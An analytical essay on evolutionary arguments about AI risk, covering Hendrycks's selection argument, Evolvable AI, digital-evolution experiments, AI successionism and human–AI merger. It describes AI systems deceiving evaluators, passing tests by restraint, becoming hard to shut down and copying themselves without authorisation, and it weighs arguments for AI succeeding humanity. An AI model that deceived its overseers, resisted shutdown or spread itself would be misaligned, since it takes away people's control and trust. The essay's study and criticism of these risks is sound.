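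The remaining condition, differential fitness, only requires that people copy some systems more than others. Hendrycks illustrates it with web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for faster and safer rivals such as Chrome, and Microsoft now promotes a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design spread even to its competitors, although no browser wanted to spread.

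This first step is the least controversial. Boudry and Friederich reject Hendrycks's conclusion but agree that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. By Hendrycks's own account, car designs and musical genres meet it too, and neither threatens to displace humanity. He replies that car designs are not agents, and that most evolving things either depend on humans or don't compete with them much. He therefore has to show in the rest of his argument that AI will be different.

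### Competition and human control

Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has spent a year writing successful advertisements from detailed instructions. The company finds it cheaper to ask for a whole campaign, and then to stop checking the results. To carry out larger plans, the AI needs access to bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire people. No single decision is reckless, and a company that refuses to give its AI this much control may lose its customers to one that does.

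War makes the pressure stronger. Hendrycks describes commanders who believe that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat. They may reasonably accept the 10 percent risk. If both sides do so and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. Neither side would have chosen that risk if it could have trusted the other to hold back.

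He also sees the trend in the history of AI. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion with explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and became much stronger but harder to understand. Language models then acquired abilities their developers had not anticipated. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that AI will become selfish, since a program can be hard to inspect and still do what its users want.

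One objection is that people choose which AI systems to copy, so the selection is artificial, like dog breeding. Hendrycks thinks the distinction makes little difference. He argues that a manager who must pick the most competitive system or go out of business has no real choice, and concludes that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich disagree and compare AI development to domestication.

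Hendrycks is right that competition narrows people's choices, but it doesn't always push them toward harm. Airlines compete fiercely, yet passengers and regulators punish the ones that crash. Competition works against safety mainly when buyers cannot see the danger or when it falls on somebody else. Hendrycks argues that buyers often cannot see the danger in AI. Developers train models by rewarding answers that people consider right, which are not always the right ones. A system that only appears useful may therefore spread as well as one that is useful, especially once its answers draw on knowledge that the people judging them lack.

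### What Hendrycks means by "selfish"

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an organism or a system spread its own information, intentionally or not. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. By one estimate, these killings account for a quarter of cub deaths. The behaviour spread because males that did this left more offspring, not because lions calculate how many descendants they will have.

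This definition is very broad. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job often counts as selfish, even if it has no idea what a human is. The power loom would count as selfish by the same standard. Hendrycks also counts AI systems as selfish if they are generous to one another but not to humans, because similar systems carry much of the same information. He notes that selfishness in this sense doesn't always involve seeking power or staying alive. A worker bee that dies defending its hive, for example, helps spread the genes it shares with its relatives.

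Because the definition is so broad, the conclusion that AI will be selfish is easier to reach and less alarming than it sounds. The alarming claims are about particular traits, such as deception and resistance to being switched off, and each needs its own argument. To explain how resistance to being switched off could spread, Hendrycks compares a system that is easy to switch off with one so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would cause chaos. People will switch off the first more often. Over time, more of the surviving systems will be hard to switch off, even if none of them tried to protect itself.

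Hendrycks's best-known example is about the instructions companies give their AI agents. A responsible company tells its agent never to break the law. A less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law, or to take the risk only if the fines don't exceed the profits. Hendrycks expects the second agent to do better in general because it can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would be profitable.

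This works if the agent judges its risks correctly. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns $1 million and carries a fine of $5 million. The shortcut pays on average if the authorities catch fewer than one offender in five. If they catch more, a well-informed agent will obey the law and do as well as its honest rival, while an agent that underestimates the risk will do worse. Customers may also avoid the agent if they learn of its instructions. The advantage therefore depends on weak enforcement and on outsiders being unable to tell the two agents apart.

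Hendrycks doubts that people will be able to tell whether an AI is selfish. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of them. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he argues that people with such inclinations mostly restrain themselves when they might be punished, and so pass the inclinations on to their children. Similarly, a selfish AI that could recognise a test might pass it by restraining itself.

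Later work supports this argument under certain conditions. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked those who fear AI for a formal model, and several have appeared since. In one, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, selection favours deception as well as capability if deceiving human evaluators raises a system's fitness above what its real ability would earn. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents competed and revised their own behaviour. Without constraints on how they changed, the agents drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies could still succeed. They also came to rationalise it, which resembles Hendrycks's earlier warning that a system might deceive people more effectively if it believed its own reassurances.

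### Why altruism might not extend to humans

Natural selection has also produced a great deal of altruism, which in biology means behaviour that reduces an organism's own reproduction while increasing another's. Vampire bats share blood with group members that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives looking after the queen's young. Hendrycks therefore needs to explain why selection would not make AI altruistic towards humans.

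One source of altruism is kin selection. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry the same gene. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, it spreads when

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring. The relatedness r is roughly how much likelier the relative is than a random member of the population to carry the gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose that an alarm call costs a gazelle one offspring on average and saves four for a relative. If the relative is a sibling, rb is 2, which exceeds the cost of 1, so selection favours calling. If it is a cousin, rb is only 0.5, so selection favours keeping quiet.

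Humans don't carry an AI system's code or weights, so their relatedness to it, r, is about zero, and no benefit to humans would make up for a cost to the AI. Two copies of the same model have an r of 1, so selection favours help between them whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Hendrycks therefore expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another over humans. (He states the condition backwards, with the ratio of cost to benefit above relatedness instead of below it, but correcting this doesn't change his conclusion.) He points out that we are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that we would not want AI to treat us as we treat cows.

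Reciprocity can produce cooperation between strangers. In the simplest case, helping pays if

wb > c,

where w is now the chance of getting the favour back and b is what the returned favour is worth. If help costs an AI 1 unit and there is a 90 percent chance that humans will return something worth 5, the expected return is 4.5, and the AI gains by helping. If AI becomes so capable that human help is worth only 0.5 to it, the expected return is 0.45, and it loses. A good reputation can take the place of direct repayment, because others may help those known to be helpful, but this too requires that somebody has something to offer. Hendrycks says that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have so little to give them in return.

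Group selection can favour altruism when groups of cooperators do better than other groups, even if selfish members do best within each group. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most others. This would protect humans only if mixed groups of humans and AI systems outcompeted groups of AI systems alone, and Hendrycks thinks they would do so only as long as the humans contributed something. Group selection can also worsen the treatment of outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop but attack members of other troops without mercy.

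The arguments about reciprocity and groups apply only once humans have little to offer. As long as AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, both mechanisms favour cooperation. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI lineages likewise gain from helping humans only until AI can restore its own systems. An AI system also doesn't have to be altruistic to be good for people. If companies copy a model because it serves its users well, helpfulness raises the model's own fitness, so Hamilton's rule does not apply.

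Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent systems would reason their way to morality. He thinks relying on this means assuming that reason can discover moral truths, that AI would act on them, and that humans would benefit if it did. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. An AI maximizing happiness in the world, for example, might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy.

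His countermeasures include better training objectives, an "artificial conscience" that blocks harmful actions, tools for inspecting a model's internals, and regulation. He also proposes a "Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's term for the state, in which a coalition of AI systems, assisted by humans, would restrain any member trying to seize power. The coalition would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, or if the members turned against humans together. He also wants people to avoid giving AI rights for several decades, so that they can still decide which systems survive. Above all, he wants companies and nations to cooperate closely enough to remove the competitive pressure.

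### Evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, develops the biological side of the argument. It is by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses; Luc Steels, an AI researcher; and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist who helped found the study of major evolutionary transitions. The paper is about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve.

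Some of this already happens under human supervision. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt generate variants of a language model's instructions, keep the ones that work best and vary them again. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. More recent systems, such as AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, write new code, test it and build on the changes that succeed.

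Evolution in software could be much faster than in animals because it has better sources of variation. If a model learns something useful on a job, developers can save the changed weights and give them to every later copy, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built at work. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Developers can also store improvements in adapters, which are small modules added to a model, or merge the weights of several models into one.

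Lineages can also borrow from one another. Bacteria, for example, can take up a gene for antibiotic resistance from an unrelated strain instead of waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a summary of the paper by the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, explains how a language model could go further by predicting which ability it needs to survive and replicate, searching public code for a program that provides it, and incorporating that program. Random mutation lacks this foresight, so in this respect the biological comparison may understate the speed of change.

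Each step makes evolution more efficient but doesn't determine which traits it favours. A company could use the same methods to develop a more honest assistant. The steps therefore don't show that replicating programs become selfish, and Müller and colleagues draw their evidence for that claim from experiments on digital evolution.

### Parasites in a computer

More than thirty years ago, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Copying errors introduced variation. Ray set no goal for the programs, so those that copied themselves most successfully became more common.

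The programs had almost no intelligence, and shorter ones spread first because they took less time to copy. Parasites then appeared, which saved more time by leaving out part of the copying machinery and using their neighbours' instead. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how some hosts later became immune to the parasites, hyper-parasites appeared that exploited other programs, and some programs began to cooperate. Cheats then invaded the cooperators.

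Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, gives the experimenter more control. Each program has its own protected memory, and the experimenter can reward programs for tasks such as adding two numbers. As *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains, the reward is extra processor time, which lets a program copy itself faster. Selection therefore favours programs that do what the experimenter wants. Parasites can evolve in Avida too, and in some experiments the contest between parasites and hosts repeatedly produced more complex functions.

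These experiments are good evidence that exploitation can arise without anyone designing it. They are weaker evidence about today's AI, because the programs in Tierra could copy themselves from the start and didn't have to satisfy users. A commercial model spreads only if somebody decides to run it. Commercial AI today therefore looks more like Avida, with customers and developers choosing what to reward. Tierra is closer to what might happen if AI systems spread on their own.

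### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways in which AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from competition in an open environment, and human control erodes. A system then spreads because it is good at persisting, gathering resources or avoiding restrictions, whether or not anyone wants it to. Müller and colleagues expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation to be the normal result.

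They think the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe, but not that it is safe. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping from the farm. But AI developers breed their systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system get around the people in charge of it, so more successful breeding may make the systems harder to control.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, note that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it mainly by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose that a system fails badly once in a million tasks. If its developers test it on 10,000 tasks, they have a 99 percent chance of seeing no such failure. If people then use it for a billion tasks, it should fail badly about a thousand times.

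One scenario could also turn into the other. Müller and colleagues argue that a system able to deceive people gains leverage over them, which could help it acquire further abilities, such as making varying copies of itself. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, or copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. These results show that some of the necessary skills exist. But an escaped population would also have to keep finding computing power while people tried to remove it, and AI still relies on humans to maintain its machines.

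To prevent the change, Müller and colleagues want human approval before any system can copy or host itself, records of where adapters and merged models come from, and routine tests that penalise deception. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institution, summarises their main recommendation as absolute and centralised human control over the reproduction of AI. That would be hard to achieve with models that anyone can download. Rana and Singh (2026) consider the distinction between the scenarios useful, but say in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot act on it until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose testing the whole system around a model, including its tools and its means of copying itself, to see how far it can evolve.

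### Danger before human-level intelligence

A species can cause great harm without being intelligent. The rabies virus manipulates mammals much as *Toxoplasma* manipulates mice. People have weaknesses, such as an appetite for sugar, that simple things can exploit. Müller and colleagues also say that current language models can already exploit the human desire for affection and attention. A system that evolved to make lonely people keep it running might need little understanding of why its behaviour worked.

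Harm can also be a side effect. As cyanobacteria thrived, the oxygen they released as waste changed the atmosphere and made much of the planet uninhabitable for organisms that oxygen poisoned. The bacteria were not deliberately competing with those organisms.

Müller and colleagues conclude that AI may become able to evolve before it matches human intelligence, and that the ability to evolve may matter more. Responding to the paper in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agrees that the debate focuses too much on human-level intelligence. He also mentions how persistent simple organisms can be. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox.

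### How selection changes the argument

Unlike the species comparison, the selection argument offers a mechanism by which more intelligent systems would come to work against humans. If systems that happen to resist shutdown or exploit their users leave more copies, those traits will become more common, even though nobody designed them and no system wanted them. The conflation objection does not apply to this step, which doesn't derive the drive to spread from intelligence. Selection produced similar behaviour in Tierra's programs, which had hardly any intelligence.

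Some writers derive self-preservation from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share subgoals such as staying in operation. In Stuart Russell's example, an AI that wants to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is dead. *Instrumental succession* objects that this reasoning presupposes a fixed goal or an existing interest in survival, and that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which AI would acquire such dispositions. It mentions Hendrycks's appeal to natural selection as one proposal. Boudry also considers selection the better-supported idea, since it has demonstrably produced selfish creatures and works in software as well as in living things. He doubts only that AI is close to the conditions in which selection would make it selfish.

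Selection might eventually produce agency as well. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that can rewrite their own values. Those that came to care only about spreading would outcompete those that also cared about beauty, friendship or people, until only the first kind was left. He calls this "fitness convergence". This claim goes much further than the rest of his argument, because it assumes that systems control their own values and that caring about anything besides spreading is a disadvantage. But parents who care about their children's happiness have not lost out to people who care only about the number of their descendants.

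Selfish AI would still need high intelligence to go from harming humans to succeeding them. Viruses and parasites have killed enormous numbers of people without displacing humanity, because people study them and develop vaccines and drugs. A population of simple, self-copying programs might likewise become a permanent and expensive nuisance, like malware. To explain why selfish AI could take control, Hendrycks returns to the species comparison. He argues that selection would lead AI to act against human interests and that its intelligence would prevent humans from stopping it.

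## AI as heir or partner in evolution

Hendrycks wants to prevent the future he predicts, but some people in the AI field expect a similar future and think humanity should welcome it. Journalists now call this position AI successionism. A few evolutionary biologists think humans and AI could instead become parts of a single organism, as two microbes did when they merged to form the ancestor of every animal cell.

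### Machines as descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. Humans inherit culture as well as genes, and culture changes far faster. Moravec expected machines eventually to maintain, copy and improve themselves, after which culture would no longer need human bodies to carry it. In *Robot* (1999), he advised people to give these offspring every advantage and to bow out once people had nothing more to contribute.

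The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. Life 1.0, such as a tree or an insect, can hardly change except by evolving. Humans are Life 2.0, because they can learn new skills and ideas but can't change their bodies much. Life 3.0 could rewrite its own software and rebuild its own hardware. The writer David Shapiro, in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), considers this scheme the best expression of the idea that humans are a stepping stone. But the classification doesn't imply that one class will replace another, even though the numbering makes it sound like a series of upgrades. Life 1.0 is still everywhere, and Tegmark himself has campaigned for limits on AI.

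Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), predicts that succession is inevitable, though he counts humans augmented by AI as successors as well as machines. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons in 2025: nobody governs humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide to stop; researchers will work out how intelligence operates; they will go beyond the human level; and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

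Sutton's last reason repeats the species comparison and needs the same missing premise about goals. But his view of evolution is nearly the opposite of Hendrycks's. Sutton thinks the universe is passing from an age of replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, to an age of design, in which intelligent beings understand and deliberately change what they make. If he is right, natural selection will matter less as AI advances, so it cannot guarantee that AI will take over.

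### From "will" to "should"

People can accept the forecast without liking it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a superintelligent AI. He said this was not the outcome he preferred, but that it was better than everybody dying.

In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton writes that one could see AI as an "inevitable next big step" for the universe, and that people should therefore welcome it with courage and pride. He also sees building intelligent machines, which would then invent things themselves, as part of humanity's role, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

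Natural selection has no fixed direction and doesn't assign roles such as heir or partner. It can even take abilities away. *Sacculina*, a relative of the barnacles, starts life as a swimming larva with legs and ends it as a mass of threads inside a crab, with no limbs or gut. The most complex organisms today are far more complex than anything alive three billion years ago, but the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained this without any drive towards complexity. Life began about as simple as it can be, so even aimless change would occasionally produce something more complex, while most organisms stayed simple.

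Even if evolution did tend towards intelligence, that would not show that the result was good. Selection favoured male lions that kill other males' cubs, but we don't take that as a reason to approve of the killing. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued in an 1893 lecture that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. An argument from what evolves to what we should want needs a premise about value, which biology does not supply.

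Even if AI succession were inevitable, that wouldn't be a reason to want it. Death is inevitable, and most people would rather delay it. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, has the same problem. Verdon speaks of "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems and wants people to help by building advanced AI as fast as possible. If such systems will emerge anyway, there is little need to help. If they might not, succession is a choice, and its supporters have to explain why it would be a good one.

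Sutton's comparison of AIs with children looks like such an explanation. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. They would not, because a child is a person whose life matters. The comparison therefore assumes that AI systems' lives matter in the same way, which is the point in dispute. It also leaves out how parents expect their grown children to treat them. Few would accept being killed by them. When the essayist asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

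### The value of future minds

That reply points to a better argument, one that does not mention evolution at all. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has made the most effort to develop it. In a June 2025 report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he describes a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so wise that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". At a symposium in New York that September, he compared consciousness to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humans carry it now, but AI might carry it much further and have kinds of experience that we cannot imagine. His case comes to something like this:

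1. What makes a life valuable is what the being can experience and do, whatever its species.
2. AI systems could experience and do far more than humans.
3. A future that belonged to them could therefore contain far more value than one that belonged to us.
4. We should prefer that future, even if humans lose their place in it.

Evolution's lack of direction is not an objection to any of this. The first premise is also defensible. If friendly and thoughtful aliens landed on Earth, it would be hard to argue that their suffering didn't count because they lacked human DNA. Google co-founder Larry Page had something similar in mind in 2015 when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a takeover by digital minds.

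The second premise depends on whether AI systems can be conscious, and neither intelligence nor agency is enough to establish that. A system could run an economy well without experiencing anything. If the successors were like that, the flame Faggella wants to preserve would go out, and by his standard the handover would be the worst thing that ever happened.

The last step is doubtful even if AI systems are conscious. Parents can believe that a neighbour's children are more gifted than their own without being obliged to leave them the house. Shapiro, who once held the successionist view, says that AI could be superior without having to take over the cosmos, and the universe seems large enough for both. The journalist Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), objects that value is always value *to* someone, and that humans are valuable to us. A successionist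 can agree and add that the future minds would be valuable to themselves. But Samuel's objection still has force for people alive now, who have their own lives and plans and have not been asked whether they accept being replaced.

Successionists also have reason to wait, by their own reckoning. If the future could last a billion years, a century spent finding out whether machines are conscious would take up one ten-millionth of it, while a handover to unconscious machines could waste all of it. Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2003 and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

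Shapiro also doubts the forecast. He argues that people want to go on existing, so there is no money to be made on a replacement for humanity. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will openly sell one, but it is less convincing against the gradual loss of control Hendrycks describes, in which each purchase benefits the buyer. Shapiro raises that possibility himself and says only that it doesn't convince him.

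*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for why the idea spreads. Thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and a story in which our replacement is heroic or inevitable takes the pain away. This may well explain some of the view's appeal, but a comforting belief can still be true, so the arguments for it still need to be answered on their merits.

### The dispute over the name

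Samuel's May 2026 article brought successionism to a wide audience. She attended the New York symposium and reported that it drew people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. One researcher from a major AI company told her that he was fine with humans not surviving, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. She concludes that the view is no longer fringe. But an invitation-only event for people interested in a worthy successor is a poor sample for judging how common the view is, and Faggella told one dissenting speaker that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

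Some of the guests hoped that AI would replace humans, while others wanted humans to change into something new, for example by merging with machines. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the label "successionist" hides how much these groups have in common. Torres says many influential people in Silicon Valley reject the idea of separate AI systems displacing us but still want "posthumans", such as minds uploaded to computers, to take over. Readers who hear only about successionists may think that everyone else in the industry wants humanity to continue.

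One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In a 2017 blog post, quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has no further role.) In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them". Musk used the bootloader image that October, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) recounts that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and read it as a readiness to replace humans with machines. Eleven years earlier, Musk had taken the opposite side in an argument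 with Page.

Torres is right that becoming posthuman and being replaced by a machine could both end with no humans left. The distinction still matters to anyone who cares whether the people alive today survive in some form. Torres also argues that hardly anyone could favour posthumans and expect ordinary humans to last, because we would be useless to them and would use up resources they wanted. This conclusion depends on what posthumans would care about, and some of them would presumably have parents or friends who had chosen to stay human.

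### What counts as a merger

Altman uses "merging" to mean anything from close friendship with a chatbot to uploading a brain. Evolutionary biologists use a stricter test and ask whether the partners reproduce as one. A woman with a brain implant doesn't pass it on to her daughter, so she and the implant are not a new kind of organism.

A major transition in individuality happens when things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit, and natural selection starts to act on that unit as a whole. The origin of complex cells is the classic example. About two billion years ago, a bacterium came to live inside another microbe, an archaeon. The two had been able to reproduce independently, but now the bacterium's descendants passed into the new cells whenever the host divided, so a bacterium that harmed its host also reduced its own chances of reproducing. Selection favoured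 the pairs that worked well together. The bacterium's descendants are now mitochondria, which release energy in nearly all our cells and keep only a remnant of their own DNA.

It is hard to see how such a partnership gets started, because selection can improve the way a pair reproduces only if the pair already reproduces as a unit. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, answers that outside conditions can at first make the pair reproduce as a unit, which he calls "ecological scaffolding".

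He illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one red and one green. Researchers put equal numbers of both in each of 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded the 30 communities furthest from an even mixture and started two new ones from samples of each of the others. After 35 rounds the communities were still mixed. When the researchers chose the survivors at random, green took over every well because green cells grew faster. The red and green cells had no relationship to begin with, yet selection acted on them as communities because of the way the researchers copied them. Rainey's theoretical work suggests that the partners would eventually evolve ways of staying together without this help, but the experiment did not test this.

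### Could humans and AI become one unit?

Selection can act on human–AI pairs only if they meet Lewontin's conditions: the pairs must differ, the differences must affect how many children people have, and the children must inherit something like their parents' pairing. Rainey thinks the first two are already partly in place, because devices adapt to their owners, and apps influence whom people meet and how they look after their health. Inheritance is missing because AI devices do not reproduce. He suggests that a simple law could make up for this: everyone would have to have an AI device, and parents would have to copy its contents onto a new one for each child. The pair would then have offspring that resembled it. People can still live without AI, whereas the devices depend on people completely, but Rainey expects selection to make the dependence mutual once the pairs reproduce.

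*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of a paper by Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg, lists early signs of a transition. AI already affects people's choice of partners and careers, people and AI shape each other's behaviour, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. In one possible future, humans would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. These signs show growing dependence, but that is not enough for a transition, since humans have depended on cooked food for a very long time without becoming part of a new organism.

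Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, separates three ways in which AI might be involved:

- Large AI systems could persist and change the conditions in which humans evolve. Today's language models roughly fit this description, but there is no reproduction of the human–AI combination.
- AI systems could reproduce and evolve on their own, and then form partnerships with humans. This would require independent AI lineages, whose interests might conflict with ours.
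- Children could inherit AI from their parents, as in the device example. This would require a reliable rule of transmission, which exists today only in fragments, such as phones and subscriptions that parents hand down.

Inheriting AI from parents is difficult because a human generation lasts about 25 years, while companies replace their models several times a year. Suppose a family's AI keeps 90 percent of its distinctive traits each year. After 25 years it would keep 0.9²⁵, or about 7 percent, so the child's version would hardly resemble the one that helped or hindered the parents. When a company sends everyone the same update, it also wipes out differences between families. Rainey's rule would have to prevent most of these changes, but few people would want their children to use software a generation out of date.

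Businesses, which Rainey also discusses, are a more plausible case. Companies compete but don't normally have offspring that resemble them. If an AI system held all of a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, somebody could copy the system to a new site and hire people to work with it, much as a hamburger chain does with a manual. Such companies could reproduce in weeks, and competition would favour those that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey expects these companies to keep the employees who comply with the AI's decisions.

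A successful whole isn't always good for its parts. Rainey notes that the archaeon's side of the partnership gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium lost most of its genes. Humans could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried, saying that many of the great transitions reduced autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. That may be true, but a more stable organisation benefits its members only if they live decently within it. Inferring that something is good because it evolved is no safer here than it was for the successionists. *Evolvable AI* treats the possibility of a major transition as a warning.

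Neither Rainey nor Hochberg says the merger will happen. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) describes Rainey's aim as working out how people could recognise such a transition. Both biologists think the outcome will depend more on governments and institutions than on technology.

Merger requires very little agency from AI. The red and green bacteria didn't try to form communities, and an AI that only answered questions could become part of an inherited partnership if people kept copying it for their children. Faggella's worthy successor needs a lot of agency, since it is supposed to decide the future of life. But he doesn't have to assume that agency comes with intelligence, because he wants people to build such a successor on purpose.

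## The objection that intelligence is not agency

Unlike Faggella, many people who warn about AI assume that a system will automatically develop agency once it is intelligent enough. The conflation objection is directed at this assumption.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and an adapted extract appears in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He says that the fear of a robot takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. He points out that jet planes fly better than eagles, yet nobody worries that jets will swoop down and seize our cattle. Human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive. Pinker thinks a system that people designed could just as easily resemble the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves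 for humans to eat.

A year later the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. They also point out that some very intelligent animals care little about rank. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and female orangutans don't seek dominance. The males of both species do fight, mostly over mates, so Zador and LeCun suspect dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. According to the technology news site The Decoder, LeCun has since added that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss.

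These examples separate intelligence from the wish to dominate, but not from agency. A female elephant with no interest in rank still defends her calf, searches for water and may eat a farmer's crops. The people who cleared the gorillas' forests weren't trying to dominate the gorillas either. An AI could displace humans in the same way if it pursued some other goal and was indifferent to them, so the critics need to show that intelligence doesn't bring agency of any kind.

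### Agency came before intelligence

Biology provides a good argument for linking intelligence with goals. Bacteria were pursuing food long before any animal had a brain, and brains later spread because they helped animals feed, escape and mate more successfully. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), the engineer Eric Drexler says that intelligence and goals were never separable in evolved organisms, since every mental ability exists only because it supported behaviour that served survival and reproduction.

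As a result, every intelligent animal has drives. This looks like evidence that intelligence produces them, until we notice that worms and oysters have drives too. Let D stand for having drives, I for being intelligent and E for having evolved by natural selection. Among living things,

P(D | I, E) = P(D | not I, E) = 1,

so intelligence makes no difference to whether an evolved creature has drives. To make a forecast about AI we would need P(D | I, not E), the chance that something intelligent has drives although it did not evolve. Animals cannot tell us this, because all of them evolved. Every intelligent animal also needs oxygen, but nobody expects a computer to suffocate.

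This reasoning also limits what the critics can conclude. Zador and LeCun write that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct" because they never went through natural selection. That is true, but AI could acquire something similar without needing it. To conclude that an AI wouldn't want to take over, they must also assume that only natural selection produces such wants. S. Abbas Raza stated this premise explicitly in 2015, in Edge's *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, where he doubts that anything less than "a fully Darwinian process of evolution" can give a creature purposes of its own. Boudry long assumed something similar about selfishness. But if the evidence from animals can't establish that intelligence produces drives, it can't establish that only evolution does either. Finding out whether AI can acquire drives another way requires studying AI itself, particularly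 what training does to it.

### Creatures and resources

Drexler calls the usual way of thinking about advanced AI the "creature frame", in which people expect a capable system to have its own goals, protect itself, resist constraints and act as a single agent. He prefers a "resource frame", in which intelligence is a pool of abilities that people can shape, combine and direct. They can then ask what to build and how to organise it, instead of what the AI will want.

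He supports this with a list of features that organisms cannot do without but AI systems can:

| Feature | Why organisms need it | How AI can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Species persist by reproducing | People can build and copy systems |
| Self-modification | Bodies have to grow, heal and learn | Developers can update a system from outside |
| Continuity | Death ends an animal's contribution to evolution | People can start a system when they need it |
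| Agency in the world | An animal has to act to survive | A system can sit in storage, or respond without starting anything |
| Goal-directedness | All of an animal's abilities serve its fitness | A system can learn many patterns of behaviour without goals of its own |

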